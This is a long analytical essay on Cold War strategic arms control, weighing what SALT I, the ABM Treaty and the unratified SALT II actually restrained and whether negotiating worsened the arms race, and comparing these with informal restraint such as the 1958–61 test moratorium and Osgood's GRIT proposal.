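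The criticism fits the Soviet Union somewhat better. Soviet flight tests of MIRVs began in 1973, after the freeze on new silos. The declared figures also show substitution, with Soviet launchers with MIRVs rising from 704 to 752 between November 1978 and June 1979 while the total number of missile launchers stayed at 2,348. Under a fixed ceiling, this was the obvious way to add warheads. But Soviet designers were following an American lead, and MIRVs are a cheap way to add warheads whether or not launchers are limited. If the Soviet Union had been free to dig more silos, it might well have put missiles with MIRVs in those too.

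A more plausible complaint is that SALT failed to stop MIRVs when there was still time. A military will not rely on a new system until it has tested it in flight, and a rival can watch the tests. SALT II later based a counting rule on such tests. Once either side had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as having MIRVs, whatever was inside it. The two governments also agreed to count every ICBM launcher around the Soviet towns of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk this way. A ban on MIRV tests in the late 1960s could probably have relied on similar evidence.

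However, the two governments may never have been willing to accept such a ban at the same time. Cameron, drawing on Maurer's work, argues that the Nixon administration used SALT to cap Soviet numbers and move the competition into technology, where the United States was stronger. MIRVs were the best example of that strength. By the time the talks were well under way, the Americans had done much of their testing, so a ban would have left the Soviet Union behind. If neither side would have agreed, the absence of a MIRV limit in 1972 is better evidence of what the two governments wanted than of any harm done by the negotiations.

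### What the Interim Agreement held back

The freeze on launchers may still have kept the Soviet Union from building some missiles. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* puts Soviet ICBM growth during the talks at about 200 a year, while the United States had added no missile launchers since 1967. Five more years at that rate would have given the Soviet Union another 1,000 ICBMs, but in 1979 it had 220 fewer than its 1972 ceiling allowed.

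The difference is too large to credit to the agreement. By 1972 the Soviet Union had already overtaken the United States in ICBMs and was about to replace many of them with MIRVed missiles, so it would probably have slowed down anyway. The submarine figures are more informative. In 1979 the Soviet Union had exactly 950 submarine launchers, the most the Interim Agreement allowed, and it had given up slightly more ICBM launchers than it had gained at sea. A country that stops exactly at a limit may well have wanted to go further. But Soviet negotiators may have secured a ceiling that matched the navy's existing plans, and the Soviet Union might have closed the old silos in any case. Maurer notes that the Soviet records that would help settle the question are scarce.

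The agreement seems to have restrained almost nothing on the American side. The United States never used its option to increase its submarine launchers to 710, and it continued work on a new ICBM (the MX), the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. Cameron says these programmes were partly a way to win conservative and Pentagon support for the agreements. Critics of SALT count this as a drawback of negotiating. Congress would also have been unlikely to pay for many more launchers even if there had been no agreement.

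Nixon thus gave up something the United States was not building in return for a limit on something the Soviet Union was building. Cameron finds that Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts but could not get a better deal while Congress opposed new weapons. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* describes the Interim Agreement as insignificant as an arms control measure. That seems slightly too harsh if the Soviet Union gave up even a few hundred missiles, but the warheads both sides added to existing launchers would have outweighed that reduction.

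### Would Congress have stopped missile defence anyway?

The ABM Treaty is more likely to have changed what the two countries built. The main objection is that the US Congress was already turning against missile defence.

In March 1969 Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a missile-defence system with about a dozen sites across the United States. That August the Senate split 50–50 over funding the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Maurer finds that by the autumn Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had concluded that Congress would not fund the full system soon. They therefore began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the two sites Congress had authorised for the United States.

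Officials at the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted low limits for a different reason, which was that they thought missile defences were dangerous in themselves. If one country could stop most of a retaliatory strike, the other would worry whether it could still deter an attack, and would have a reason to build more missiles or fire first in a crisis. In April 1970 the Americans proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted the idea in principle.

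On this evidence, the treaty may have done little more than record a limit that the Senate was going to impose. The United States built its one permitted site in North Dakota and shut it down in 1976, after only a few months of full operation. The closure seems to support that view, but it doesn't show what Congress would have done without a treaty, because the treaty's limit of 100 interceptors helps explain why Congress saw little point in running the site.

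Maurer also reports that Senate debates in the summer of 1970 indicated that Congress might fund extra sites if they protected only missile fields. Laird and Packard then regretted the offer the Soviets had accepted. The Pentagon began to insist on four American sites for each Soviet one, and the American delegation later came down to two for one. Laird and Packard went on to propose thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos, with the Soviet Union still limited to its one site at Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, rejected this because they had concluded that the Soviets would accept only equality.

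Laird and Packard had an incentive to be optimistic, but they had just lost most of a fight with Congress and knew its mood. If their expectation of four sites was roughly right, the treaty cut American missile defence to one site from perhaps two to four, rather than from twelve. That would be a real but fairly small effect in the 1970s.

It is even harder to say what the Soviet Union, which had no Congress to restrain it, would have built without a treaty. Cameron describes Moscow as seeking a treaty to limit the technologically advanced American defences, which suggests that it expected to lose a race in them. Without one, it might have expanded its own defences or built more missiles to overwhelm the American ones. The possibility of a missile buildup is one reason to think the treaty helped limit offensive weapons too. But one of the main military arguments for MIRVs was that they could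 saturate a defence, and both countries kept deploying them after agreeing not to build such defences.

The treaty probably mattered more as time went on. Congress sets funding year by year, and opposition that owed much to the Vietnam War might not have lasted. The treaty was still in force in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted to test new defences under its Strategic Defense Initiative and had to argue over what the text allowed. Maurer thinks the technology was too immature to deploy then in any case.

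By the late 1990s, many supporters of missile defence thought the technology was ready. President Bill Clinton tried to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow more American defences, but Russia refused, and in December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw. Maurer writes that the withdrawal set off a wave of testing and deployment. The United States had to leave the treaty before it could do what it wanted, so the treaty was presumably holding it back. This is the clearest sign in the SALT record that an agreement restrained a country.

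The treaty's text also helped distinguish missile defences from air-defence missiles and early-warning radars, which can look much like parts of one. Two countries with only a tacit understanding would have struggled to agree on the distinction. The treaty prohibited testing air-defence missiles against strategic missiles and required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. When the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, American officials could point to a specific clause that it broke. Edelman says Moscow had to clean up its record on such matters before the successful agreements of the late Cold War were possible.

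### What the Americans wanted from SALT

The American officials who supported the ABM Treaty disagreed about its purpose. In a May 1969 memorandum, Kissinger wanted a deal that would preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Maurer argues that Nixon could build a coalition because officials who wanted stability and those who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union were looking at different periods. The first group got firm limits immediately, while the second got time, because the treaty held back Soviet deployment but allowed research and some testing. The second group also insisted on the withdrawal clause, which the Soviet delegation considered unnecessary.

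The 1972 bargain therefore combined stability and advantage. Maurer dates the third purpose, disarmament, to the 1980s, when campaigners took up the treaty because they believed deep cuts in missiles would be possible only if neither side had a large defence. Verdicts on the American withdrawal depend on which purpose people had in mind. Those who thought missile defence was inherently dangerous saw the withdrawal as a betrayal of the treaty. Laird's successors thought the treaty had served its purpose by delaying Soviet and Russian defences until the United States was ready to build its own.

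Cameron thinks even this account of American aims is too narrow. He argues that both superpowers used arms control to preserve their position in the world. They worried about West Germany's nuclear ambitions, the spread of nuclear weapons to other states, and growing discontent with the Cold War among their allies and at home. By late 1970 Nixon's efforts to end the war in Vietnam had produced little, and the White House pushed the arms talks forward to show that his promise of peace was yielding results. The talks led to a framework agreement on 20 May 1971 that linked a treaty on defences to "certain measures" on offensive missiles.

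On Cameron's view, the new American weapons that SALT allowed were partly a benefit, because they helped convince allies that the United States would still defend them. That gave countries such as West Germany less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. If so, warhead totals understate what SALT achieved. But the claim is hard to test, because West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, when the talks had barely begun, and it depended on American protection with or without SALT.

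### SALT II without ratification

The main figures in SALT II came from a meeting at Vladivostok in November 1974, where Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on equal totals. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* lists them as 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. The final treaty kept these ceilings, required a later cut from 2,400 to 2,250, and counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles towards the 1,320. The table compares the treaty's limits with the forces each side declared in June 1979.

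| | Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Launchers with MIRVs plus cruise-missile bombers | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Launchers with MIRVs | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| ICBM launchers with MIRVs | 820 | 550 | 608 |

The first ceiling would have required the Soviet Union to give up 254 launchers or bombers by the end of 1981 and the United States to give up 33. The other ceilings left both countries plenty of room to add MIRVs.

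SALT II also limited warheads for the first time, indirectly, by capping the number on each type of missile. No ICBM could carry more than ten, and existing types could carry no more than they had carried in tests. The United States agreed to keep its Minuteman III missiles at three warheads, although it had tested them with seven, a difference of 2,200 warheads across 550 missiles. But according to the same clause, the United States had no plans to go above three, so it gave up very little. The cap was probably more valuable on the largest Soviet missiles, which could lift more than ten warheads. Putting fifteen on each instead of ten would have added 500 warheads for every hundred missiles. Even with the caps, a country that filled its allowance of 820 with ten-warhead missiles could have had 8,200 warheads on those missiles alone.

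The treaty did not cover the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that the Americans suspected could reach the United States. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the bomber that ability, and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States considered these promises essential to the treaty.

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan he asked senators to delay the vote, and they never held one. The Soviet Union did not ratify the treaty either. Even so, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that both countries honoured its terms until 1986. Ronald Reagan had serious doubts about the treaty, but in 1982 he decided not to undercut it, or the expired Interim Agreement, as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He explained the policy in *Statement on Soviet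 and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1986).

This restraint required the United States to give up some weapons, at least towards the end. As it equipped more B-52 bombers with cruise missiles, it dismantled ageing Poseidon submarines to stay within the limit of 1,320, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, which opposed unconditional observance, estimated that staying within the limits would make the United States dismantle between 1,320 and 2,240 MIRV warheads by 1991. It calculated that the Soviet Union would have to dismantle about 558 missiles, only 112 of them with MIRVs.

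On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that SALT would no longer govern American decisions. He accused the Soviet Union of deploying a second new type of ICBM when the treaty allowed one, and of encrypting signals from missile tests in a way that hindered verification. In place of the SALT limits, he made a unilateral promise that the United States would not deploy more strategic delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union, provided the threat did not change significantly.

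The United States exceeded the SALT II limit on 28 November 1986, when the 131st B-52 with cruise missiles landed at an air base in Texas. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Break SALT II Limit on Friday* reported that Reagan had decided against offsetting cuts that the administration had considered. Military need does not seem to have determined the date. Earlier that year, a secret *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter) to President Reagan* had advised that waiting until late 1986 would carry no significant military penalty, and warned that exceeding the limit just before the November elections would make it a partisan issue.

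The two countries mostly kept to an unratified treaty for seven years, but this is weak evidence that ratification doesn't matter, because the United States had little to give up for much of that time. In 1979 it was 271 weapons below the limit of 1,320, and it could add MIRVs and cruise-missile bombers for several years before it had to remove anything. The United States did not observe the limit for long once doing so meant regularly removing weapons. The Soviet Union never made the cut to 2,250. The treaty's deadlines for dismantling weapons depended on its entry into force, so Moscow had no legal duty to meet them.

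The limits the two governments did observe still depended on negotiation. They had agreed on ceilings, rules for counting launchers and a shared set of figures, and the 1972 agreements had already given them a joint body for disputes, the Standing Consultative Commission. Each could therefore tell fairly precisely what restraint it was matching, which would have been much harder if neither had ever signed anything.

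Ratifying SALT II might not have kept the United States in it much longer. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985, and a party could have left earlier by giving six months' notice and explaining which events threatened its supreme interests. Reagan made his announcement six months and a day before the bomber landed in Texas, which would have satisfied the notice period.

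## Can negotiating make an arms race worse?

By the mid-1980s, conservatives complained that arms control had not slowed the Soviet build-up, and liberals complained that it had not slowed anyone's. Most of these critics thought the talks had achieved too little, but Schelling wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in the winter of 1985–86 that it often looked as though it was "the arms negotiations that are driving the arms race". Michael Krepon quotes and answers him in *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013), which borrows the title of Schelling's article. If Schelling was right, negotiating a treaty could leave two rivals worse off than if they had never started, even if both obeyed it.

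### Who the critics were

Schelling wanted the superpowers to hold back and thought their negotiators had forgotten why. Other critics who wanted restraint hoped to get more of it without treaties. In the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (1984), the agency's director, Kenneth Adelman, proposed that each government take steps to make its own forces less threatening. The governments would announce these steps as national policy and discuss them with each other, without having to sign an agreement. Adelman expected this approach to bring results sooner than treaties and be easier to adjust, but he wanted it to supplement treaties rather than replace them.

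Adelman spent most of his article explaining why treaties with Moscow were so difficult. For example, nobody could verify them perfectly, and the two countries' forces were too different to compare easily. In a withering reply in The New York Review of Books in February 1985, the reviewer argued that these problems would be at least as bad without a treaty. That is true of monitoring, but a government acting without a treaty can live with more uncertainty because it can reverse a step as soon as it has doubts. It also doesn't have to settle which weapons are equivalent before it begins. The reviewer distrusted negotiation too, and wanted each superpower to decide for itself how few weapons it needed for deterrence.

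Other critics doubted that the rival would hold back under any arrangement. The Heritage Foundation's *The Limits of Arm Control* argued that the Soviet Union rejected nuclear parity as a goal and used the talks to block American programmes. The strategist Colin Gray made the general case in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, took up Gray's argument and subtitle in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), which holds that Russia and China want to overturn the international order the United States wants to preserve, so they have no use for what Americans call stability.

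These critics' argument also counts against informal restraint, even though they are sometimes quoted in support of it. Trachtenberg writes that Moscow has no interest in "mutual restraint" and dismisses American proposals for it. In game theory terms, he thinks the rivals are in deadlock. Schelling and Adelman thought both sides could gain from restraint, so their complaints bear more directly on whether a treaty is the best way to get it.

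### Weapons built to be traded away

A bargaining chip is a weapon programme that a government starts or continues in order to trade it away in negotiations. But the programme soon gains other supporters. Officers make plans that depend on it, and members of Congress want the jobs it provides. If the rival offers too little for it, the government has to build the weapon or admit that it was bluffing.

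The long-range cruise missile is a well-known example. In 1973 Henry Kissinger urged the Pentagon to fund it, partly as something to trade in the SALT II talks. The Pentagon came to want it for its own sake, and in 1986 cruise missiles took the United States over the SALT II treaty's limit.

Adelman favoured most of the new American weapons, but he condemned justifying them as bargaining chips. He wrote that governments seldom discard such weapons, and that the practice had wasted money and credibility. Tying a weapon to negotiations can also give the rival a say over it. A House amendment of May 1984 made the MX missile depend on the Geneva talks, which the Soviets had left. By Adelman's account, Moscow could almost certainly have stopped the missile just by returning to the talks. Bunn (1990), a committed defender of treaties, concedes in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* that new weapons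 are often justified as bargaining chips for negotiations.

It is harder to show that the United States would not have built the weapons anyway. Four presidents and a bipartisan commission had judged the MX missile critical to American defence, so the missile had strong backing apart from the talks. But Adelman also thought a president had to have talks under way to get Congress to pay for controversial weapons. If he was right, negotiation probably helped some of them get funded.

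Negotiation can also add weapons through the deals a president makes at home. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, describes how presidents have to make concessions to officials who dislike a treaty to win their public support. Laird and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made a broad programme of new strategic weapons a fairly explicit condition of backing the SALT agreements of 1972. Because the military's opinion carries great weight in the Senate, a treaty gives the Joint Chiefs bargaining power they would not have if the president limited weapons unilaterally.

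An important exception to Adelman's warning about bargaining chips came within three years. In 1979 NATO had decided to put new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate over them. Adelman thought this had caused far more problems than it solved, because it invited the Soviets to stir up European opposition. *The New York Review of Books* also dismissed Reagan's "zero option", under which neither side would have such missiles, writing that hardly anyone had taken it seriously. The INF Treaty of 1987 then eliminated the missiles on both sides. The Americans had to go to the expense of building and deploying theirs first, but they did trade them away.

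### The pursuit of equal numbers

Schelling's deeper complaint was that negotiators had stopped asking what kinds of weapons each side had and now only counted them. He called the proposals on offensive weapons "mostly mindless". He wanted both countries to have weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate, but could not destroy the other side's weapons in a surprise attack.

Warhead totals can mislead because the incentive to strike first also depends on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads, and that two warheads aimed at a silo are certain to destroy the missile inside. If each country has 100 missiles with ten warheads apiece, an attacker can destroy the other's whole force by firing 20 missiles, and will have 80 left. If each has 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece, an attacker that fires everything will destroy only half of the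 other's force. The countries with ten-warhead missiles therefore have a strong reason to shoot first in a crisis. Halving their forces wouldn't help, because ten missiles could then destroy fifty.

Negotiation encourages the two sides to count weapons because they need a common unit, and domestic politics reinforces the habit. After the Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States, Congress passed the Jackson Amendment, which required equality in any later treaty. When two forces differ, the easiest equal limit to agree on is one high enough that neither side has to give up much. The SALT II ceiling on launchers with MIRVs and cruise-missile bombers fits this pattern, since both countries were well below it when they signed.

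Schelling's criticism of SALT II therefore seems largely justified, but it doesn't apply to every numerical limit. Bunn calculated that START, the treaty that followed SALT, would cut overall strategic forces by only 10 to 20 per cent because of exclusions and generous counting rules. But it would halve the number of Soviet missile warheads, which he considered the most worrying part of the Soviet arsenal. Krepon defends counting because he thinks other countries use the totals to judge whether the nuclear powers are moving towards disarmament, and that this movement helps sustain the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

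### Competition in whatever the treaty leaves out

Adelman compared a partial arms agreement to a balloon, which bulges in one place when pressed in another. A ceiling on one weapon frees money and engineers for the next best weapon. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number of battleships but not the number of cruisers, although it capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at eight inches. The main navies then competed to build cruisers of exactly that specification, until a 1930 treaty limited the British, American and Japanese cruiser fleets as well.

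SALT did not start the American MIRV programme, which people usually cite as the nuclear example of negotiations making an arms race worse. The naval case is more convincing because navies built cruisers up to the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. Even so, these cruisers were cheaper than the battleships the same countries might otherwise have built.

Adelman also saw that the need for verification could push states towards the wrong weapons. A mobile missile is hard to find, so its owner can wait out a crisis without fearing that a surprise attack will destroy it, but it is also hard for inspectors or satellites to count. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to count but also easy to hit. A treaty that permits only what the parties can count may therefore discourage the weapons that Schelling thought safest. Adelman's agency wanted a treaty with stringent verification, and he acknowledged that this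 meant hard choices.

Bunn replies that competition also shifts when states cut weapons on their own. In 1990 the Pentagon was developing several anti-satellite weapons while its overall budget fell. A finance ministry will cut whatever costs most, which may not be what other states fear most. Negotiators can at least direct the cuts towards the forces that each side finds most threatening.

The balloon effect is real, but it makes a treaty harmful only if the competition the treaty encourages is worse than the competition it stops. Miller found the limits of the 1970s modest and knew how far warhead numbers had grown, but he still judged the result considerably better than having no limits. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, makes a similar claim about binding, verified agreements in general, though he says only that they "arguably" kept the nuclear race from getting worse.

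### Do agreements lull a country?

Critics of arms control often say it lulls democracies into neglecting their defences. Adelman traces the idea to Defense Secretary James Forrestal, who worried in 1947 that Americans would mistake discussion of disarmament for disarmament itself. Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, argues that the United States reduced its arsenal under treaties but often failed to modernise what was left, while Moscow kept developing better weapons.

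*Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987) checked common claims about the effects of arms control against the history of particular agreements. In it, Sean Lynn-Jones examined whether agreements had lulled the United States or stimulated its defence effort. A review in *Foreign Affairs* asked whether agreements led the country to spend less on defence, and reported that the book's evidence suggested "quite the contrary". The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had commissioned the study, and Krepon lists both editors among those who had predicted the death of arms control a few years earlier, so they were not arms-control enthusiasts.

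The budget figures fit this finding better than they fit the lulling theory. Adelman complained that by the mid-1970s American defence spending had been falling in real terms for seven years. The decline therefore began in about 1968, before the SALT talks opened, and for most of it the United States was winding down its war in Vietnam. The country also kept modernising its nuclear forces. Miller lists two new types of submarine missile and a new MIRVed ICBM that it deployed in the 1970s while developing a further generation of weapons. Adelman could reply that by 1981 only the submarine force still had a production line open, but the United States had added thousands of warheads to its missiles over the previous decade.

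The public does not seem to have been very trusting either. A poll in April 1984 found that some 70 per cent of Americans thought the Soviets were cheating on existing agreements. The Committee on the Present Danger, which had campaigned against SALT II, commissioned the poll, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

Trachtenberg's argument looks stronger for the years after 1991, when the United States did put off replacing many of its nuclear weapons. But its main rival had just collapsed, which would have been a good reason to delay with or without a treaty. The lulling claim is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about bargaining chips, because talks can't easily make Congress too complacent to buy weapons and also persuade it to buy them. Both could happen if, say, the talks increased support for the MX while weakening support for the rest of the defence budget, but nobody has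 shown that they did. Adelman thought that by 1984 Forrestal's worry was less valid than it had been.

The deals with Laird and the Joint Chiefs show one way a treaty can increase defence spending. The total effect of treaties on spending is unknown, because there have been only a few major agreements, and wars and elections have affected budgets at least as much.

### Waiting for the other side

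Negotiating gives a state a reason to keep weapons it has decided it doesn't need, since it might get something in return for giving them up. Adelman wrote that arms talks had at times helped keep obsolete and even dangerous nuclear weapons in the American arsenal as leverage, though he didn't say which ones. He contrasted this with NATO's decision to withdraw 2,400 nuclear weapons on its own over about five years, which he was confident would not have happened if it had depended on a treaty.

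The clearest example comes from Bunn's defence of treaties. In 1990, both alliances in Europe were cutting their armies while they negotiated the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). Bunn reports that the Bush administration tried hard to resist large cuts in NATO forces until the treaty was complete. He uses this to show that governments find it easier to cut when they can point to cuts by the other side, but it also shows a government putting off cuts because it expected a treaty.

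The delay can be long, because domestic politics keeps interrupting negotiations. Gerald Ford put the nearly finished SALT II talks on hold in 1976 while Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination. Miller estimates that a new administration usually needs about a year to work out its policy and that election years are often lost as well, so as many as two years in every four may be bad for negotiating. In Central Europe, talks on conventional forces went on for more than a decade without producing anything.

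How much harm talks do by delaying cuts depends on how much a state would have cut without them. Bunn notes that in 1990 unilateral cuts to conventional forces were outpacing negotiations, but that states had made few unilateral cuts to strategic nuclear forces. Negotiation can't have delayed much where neither government was planning to cut.

A state that waits for a treaty has a better chance that the cuts will last. Bunn points out that the United States and the Soviet Union made several reciprocal gestures in 1963 and 1964, but the only arms restraint from that period still in place in 1990 was the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they had ratified. He also thinks that fear of a change in Soviet policy made it more urgent to sign treaties, because reversing course is slow and expensive for a government that has destroyed its weapons under one. That fear was sensible in 1990, when nobody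 knew how long Mikhail Gorbachev would stay in power. It would be a weaker reason to wait if the weapons were obsolete and nobody was likely to want them back.

### Quarrels over compliance

States can argue about whether a rival has broken a commitment only if the rival has made one. SALT II allowed only one new type of ICBM, so the parties had to decide when a modified missile counted as new. Adelman compared this to deciding when a renovated car counts as a new model. The resulting dispute over the Soviet SS-25 worsened relations and did little to limit arms.

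The accusations multiplied under Reagan. White House reports alleged seven Soviet violations in 1984, thirteen in 1985 and eighteen in 1986, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*. A 1988 study directed by Gloria Duffy found all but one of the allegations inaccurate, ambiguous or no longer relevant. That suggests people who opposed arms control for other reasons were using the treaties as a source of complaints. But some complaints were sound, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation.

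Adelman was more troubled by how little anyone could do about a real violation. President Carter had said in 1979 that any Soviet breach of SALT II would have very severe consequences, but when Reagan published his list of alleged Soviet violations in January 1984, the public and other governments barely reacted. Renouncing a treaty that the other side has broken is legal but may be unwise. For instance, the United States would have gained nothing by leaving the Geneva Protocol after others used chemical weapons, because it did not want to use them itself. Adelman concluded that a prohibition obeyed only by open societies amounts to unintended unilateral disarmament. That would be a serious harm, but only if the violations were large enough to matter militarily, and most of those alleged in the 1980s were not.

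Avoiding detailed terms doesn't prevent disputes. The 1974 Vladivostok accord consisted of broad principles, and Adelman himself notes that the United States and the Soviet Union then disagreed about whether it covered cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber. Bunn points out that when the Soviet Union began unilaterally withdrawing divisions from Eastern Europe, Western governments could not tell what it was doing with the equipment. Treaties probably make disputes more public and legalistic, but they also provide some means of settling them.

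### Is arms control possible only when nobody needs it?

Trachtenberg reports that Gray often said arms control works best when it is needed least. On this view, the United States doesn't need a treaty with Britain or France, and it can't get a useful one from states that want to displace it. If that were always true, treaties would never add anything. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings September 2025* (2025) applies the idea to the present and puts the odds of any agreement that serves American interests at "slim to nonexistent".

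The historical record does not support such a strong claim. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the ABM Treaty while on opposite sides of the Vietnam War. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* looks beyond American–Russian cases and also finds that states can reach agreements when relations are tense. Jervis's explanation is that nuclear weapons increase the interest that even bitter enemies share in avoiding war.

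Trachtenberg's argument does not show that agreement with Russia and China is impossible. They may want a different world order and still prefer fewer weapons on all sides to an expensive race that leaves them no better placed to get it. He would have to show that they prefer the race. Their nuclear build-ups are consistent with that preference, but states in a prisoner's dilemma would also build up, even though each would prefer that all sides held back.

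A weaker version of Gray's claim is much more plausible. Jervis observes that arms control made unprecedented progress just as the Soviet system was liberalising, and he credits liberalisation more than new technology or clever proposals. Better relations made much deeper cuts possible, which is roughly what Gray would have expected. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, explains the recent decline differently. He thinks new technologies, rivalries among several powers and domestic politics that punish compromise have undone the old agreements, perhaps beyond repair. If he is right, even rivals who would both gain from restraint may now find it hard to negotiate a treaty.

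## How well has restraint without a treaty worked?

Rivals who can't agree on a treaty have often tried to hold back without one. *Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway 1998) describes nine such attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union during and just after the Cold War, and governments have made others since. The table compares six of the most important cases.

| Case | First mover | Rival's answer | How each side knew | How long it lasted | How it ended |
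|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | Soviet Union, March 1958 | The United States and Britain stopped that autumn | Seismic stations and air samples, with doubts about small underground tests | 34 months | The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 |
| Tests in the atmosphere | United States, June 1963 | The Soviet Union accepted a partial ban within weeks | Air samples and other remote sensors | Two months as a pledge | The Limited Test Ban Treaty replaced it |
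| Biological weapons | United States, November 1969 | The Soviet Union signed a convention and cheated | No reliable means | No end date | Russia admitted the cheating in 1992 |
| Tests of anti-satellite weapons | Soviet Union, 1983 | Congress stopped American tests in 1986 | Radar and telescopes | About nine years on both sides | Congress stopped renewing its ban after 1995 |
| Short-range nuclear weapons | United States, September 1991 | The Soviet Union answered in eight days | Satellites and the other side's statements | No end date | Dispute over Russian compliance |
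| Today's nuclear test moratoria | Soviet Union, 1990–91 | The other four main nuclear powers had stopped by 1996 | A worldwide sensor network | Three decades | Still in place, but under strain |

How well restraint has worked depends partly on which cases count as attempts. The United States stopped adding missile launchers in the late 1960s, and Carnesale and Haass treat this as restraint that the Soviet Union did not reciprocate. Bunn and Holloway exclude the case because the United States was adding MIRVs at the time and, as far as they know, had not asked for anything in return.

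### The test moratorium of 1958–61

Public alarm over nuclear testing grew after a 1954 American test in the Pacific spread fallout over a wide area. In March 1958 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing, but reserved the right to resume if the other nuclear powers carried on. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so he gave up little by making the offer and embarrassed them. President Eisenhower completed the American series and then stopped testing when talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva at the end of October. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November before stopping too.

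Eisenhower had made American restraint conditional on Soviet restraint. At the end of 1959 he announced that the United States considered itself free to resume nuclear testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would test again, citing the French tests as a justification. It carried out more than fifty tests by early November, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks of the first Soviet test.

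A test series that large takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been getting ready while its diplomats were still discussing a ban in Geneva. This broke no promise, because neither side had said anything about preparations. A treaty might not have forbidden preparations either, but it would probably have required notice before a party withdrew. The 1963 test ban requires three months' notice, which would have given the United States some of the time it needed to catch up.

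Nobody has shown that either country secretly exploded a full-scale bomb during the moratorium, though neither could rule out small underground tests by the other. The United States also interpreted the moratorium loosely. Scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran about three dozen experiments in which nuclear material briefly began a chain reaction, releasing less energy than a pound of explosive. American officials did not regard these as tests, and the two countries had no agreed text that settled whether they were.

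Both governments had said the moratorium was meant to help them negotiate a permanent ban, and by that standard it failed. Still, the three countries went nearly three years without an announced test. Sceptics of restraint without a treaty might have predicted a shorter pause, given that an American U-2 spy plane was shot down and the Berlin crisis began during that time.

### Osgood's plan and the experiments

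Osgood developed GRIT, a plan for a series of small conciliatory steps, in these same years. Under its rules, a government announces each step, carries it out on schedule whatever the rival says, and invites a response without demanding a particular one. It spreads the steps across different fields and regions, and continues for some time even if the rival doesn't respond. It keeps its ability to retaliate throughout, and responds firmly if the rival takes advantage.

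Bunn and Holloway illustrate the plan with a government that removes 50 warheads from missiles it intends to scrap, does the work where the rival's satellites can see it, says that more will follow and invites similar steps. A government using tit-for-tat would remove the 50 and then wait. Under a third method, which they call conditional reciprocity, a government would offer to remove 100 if the rival did the same. This is close to ordinary bargaining, but without a signed agreement.

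In an experiment published in 1968, the psychologists Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick tested Osgood's idea by having male students play a form of the prisoner's dilemma presented as an arms race. Each player had a stock of missiles and could convert some of them into factories. Both did well if both converted, but a player who kept more missiles than his opponent gained at the opponent's expense. Some students played each other. Others unknowingly played against a fixed strategy that either matched the student's previous level of disarmament or went slightly further. Students disarmed more against both fixed strategies than against each other. The strategy that went further did well when it came with honest announcements, but its advantage over matching was small.

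Svenn Lindskold and a colleague reported stronger results in 1978. Their subjects played a prisoner's dilemma, either alone or in groups of three, against an opponent whose moves the experimenters controlled. When the opponent said it wanted to cooperate, announced its cooperative moves and then made them, both individuals and groups cooperated more than they did against an opponent playing tit-for-tat.

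These experiments support Osgood's view that explaining a concession makes it more effective, but they are much weaker evidence about governments. The students risked very little, could see exactly what their opponent had done, and didn't have to face a legislature or a general staff. The announcements they heard were also true. The political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman studied records of how the great powers had treated one another, and Bunn and Holloway report that this work also found GRIT much more effective than tit-for-tat. A single friendly act, with no request for a response, seems to have been too little to overcome the other side's bureaucratic inertia.

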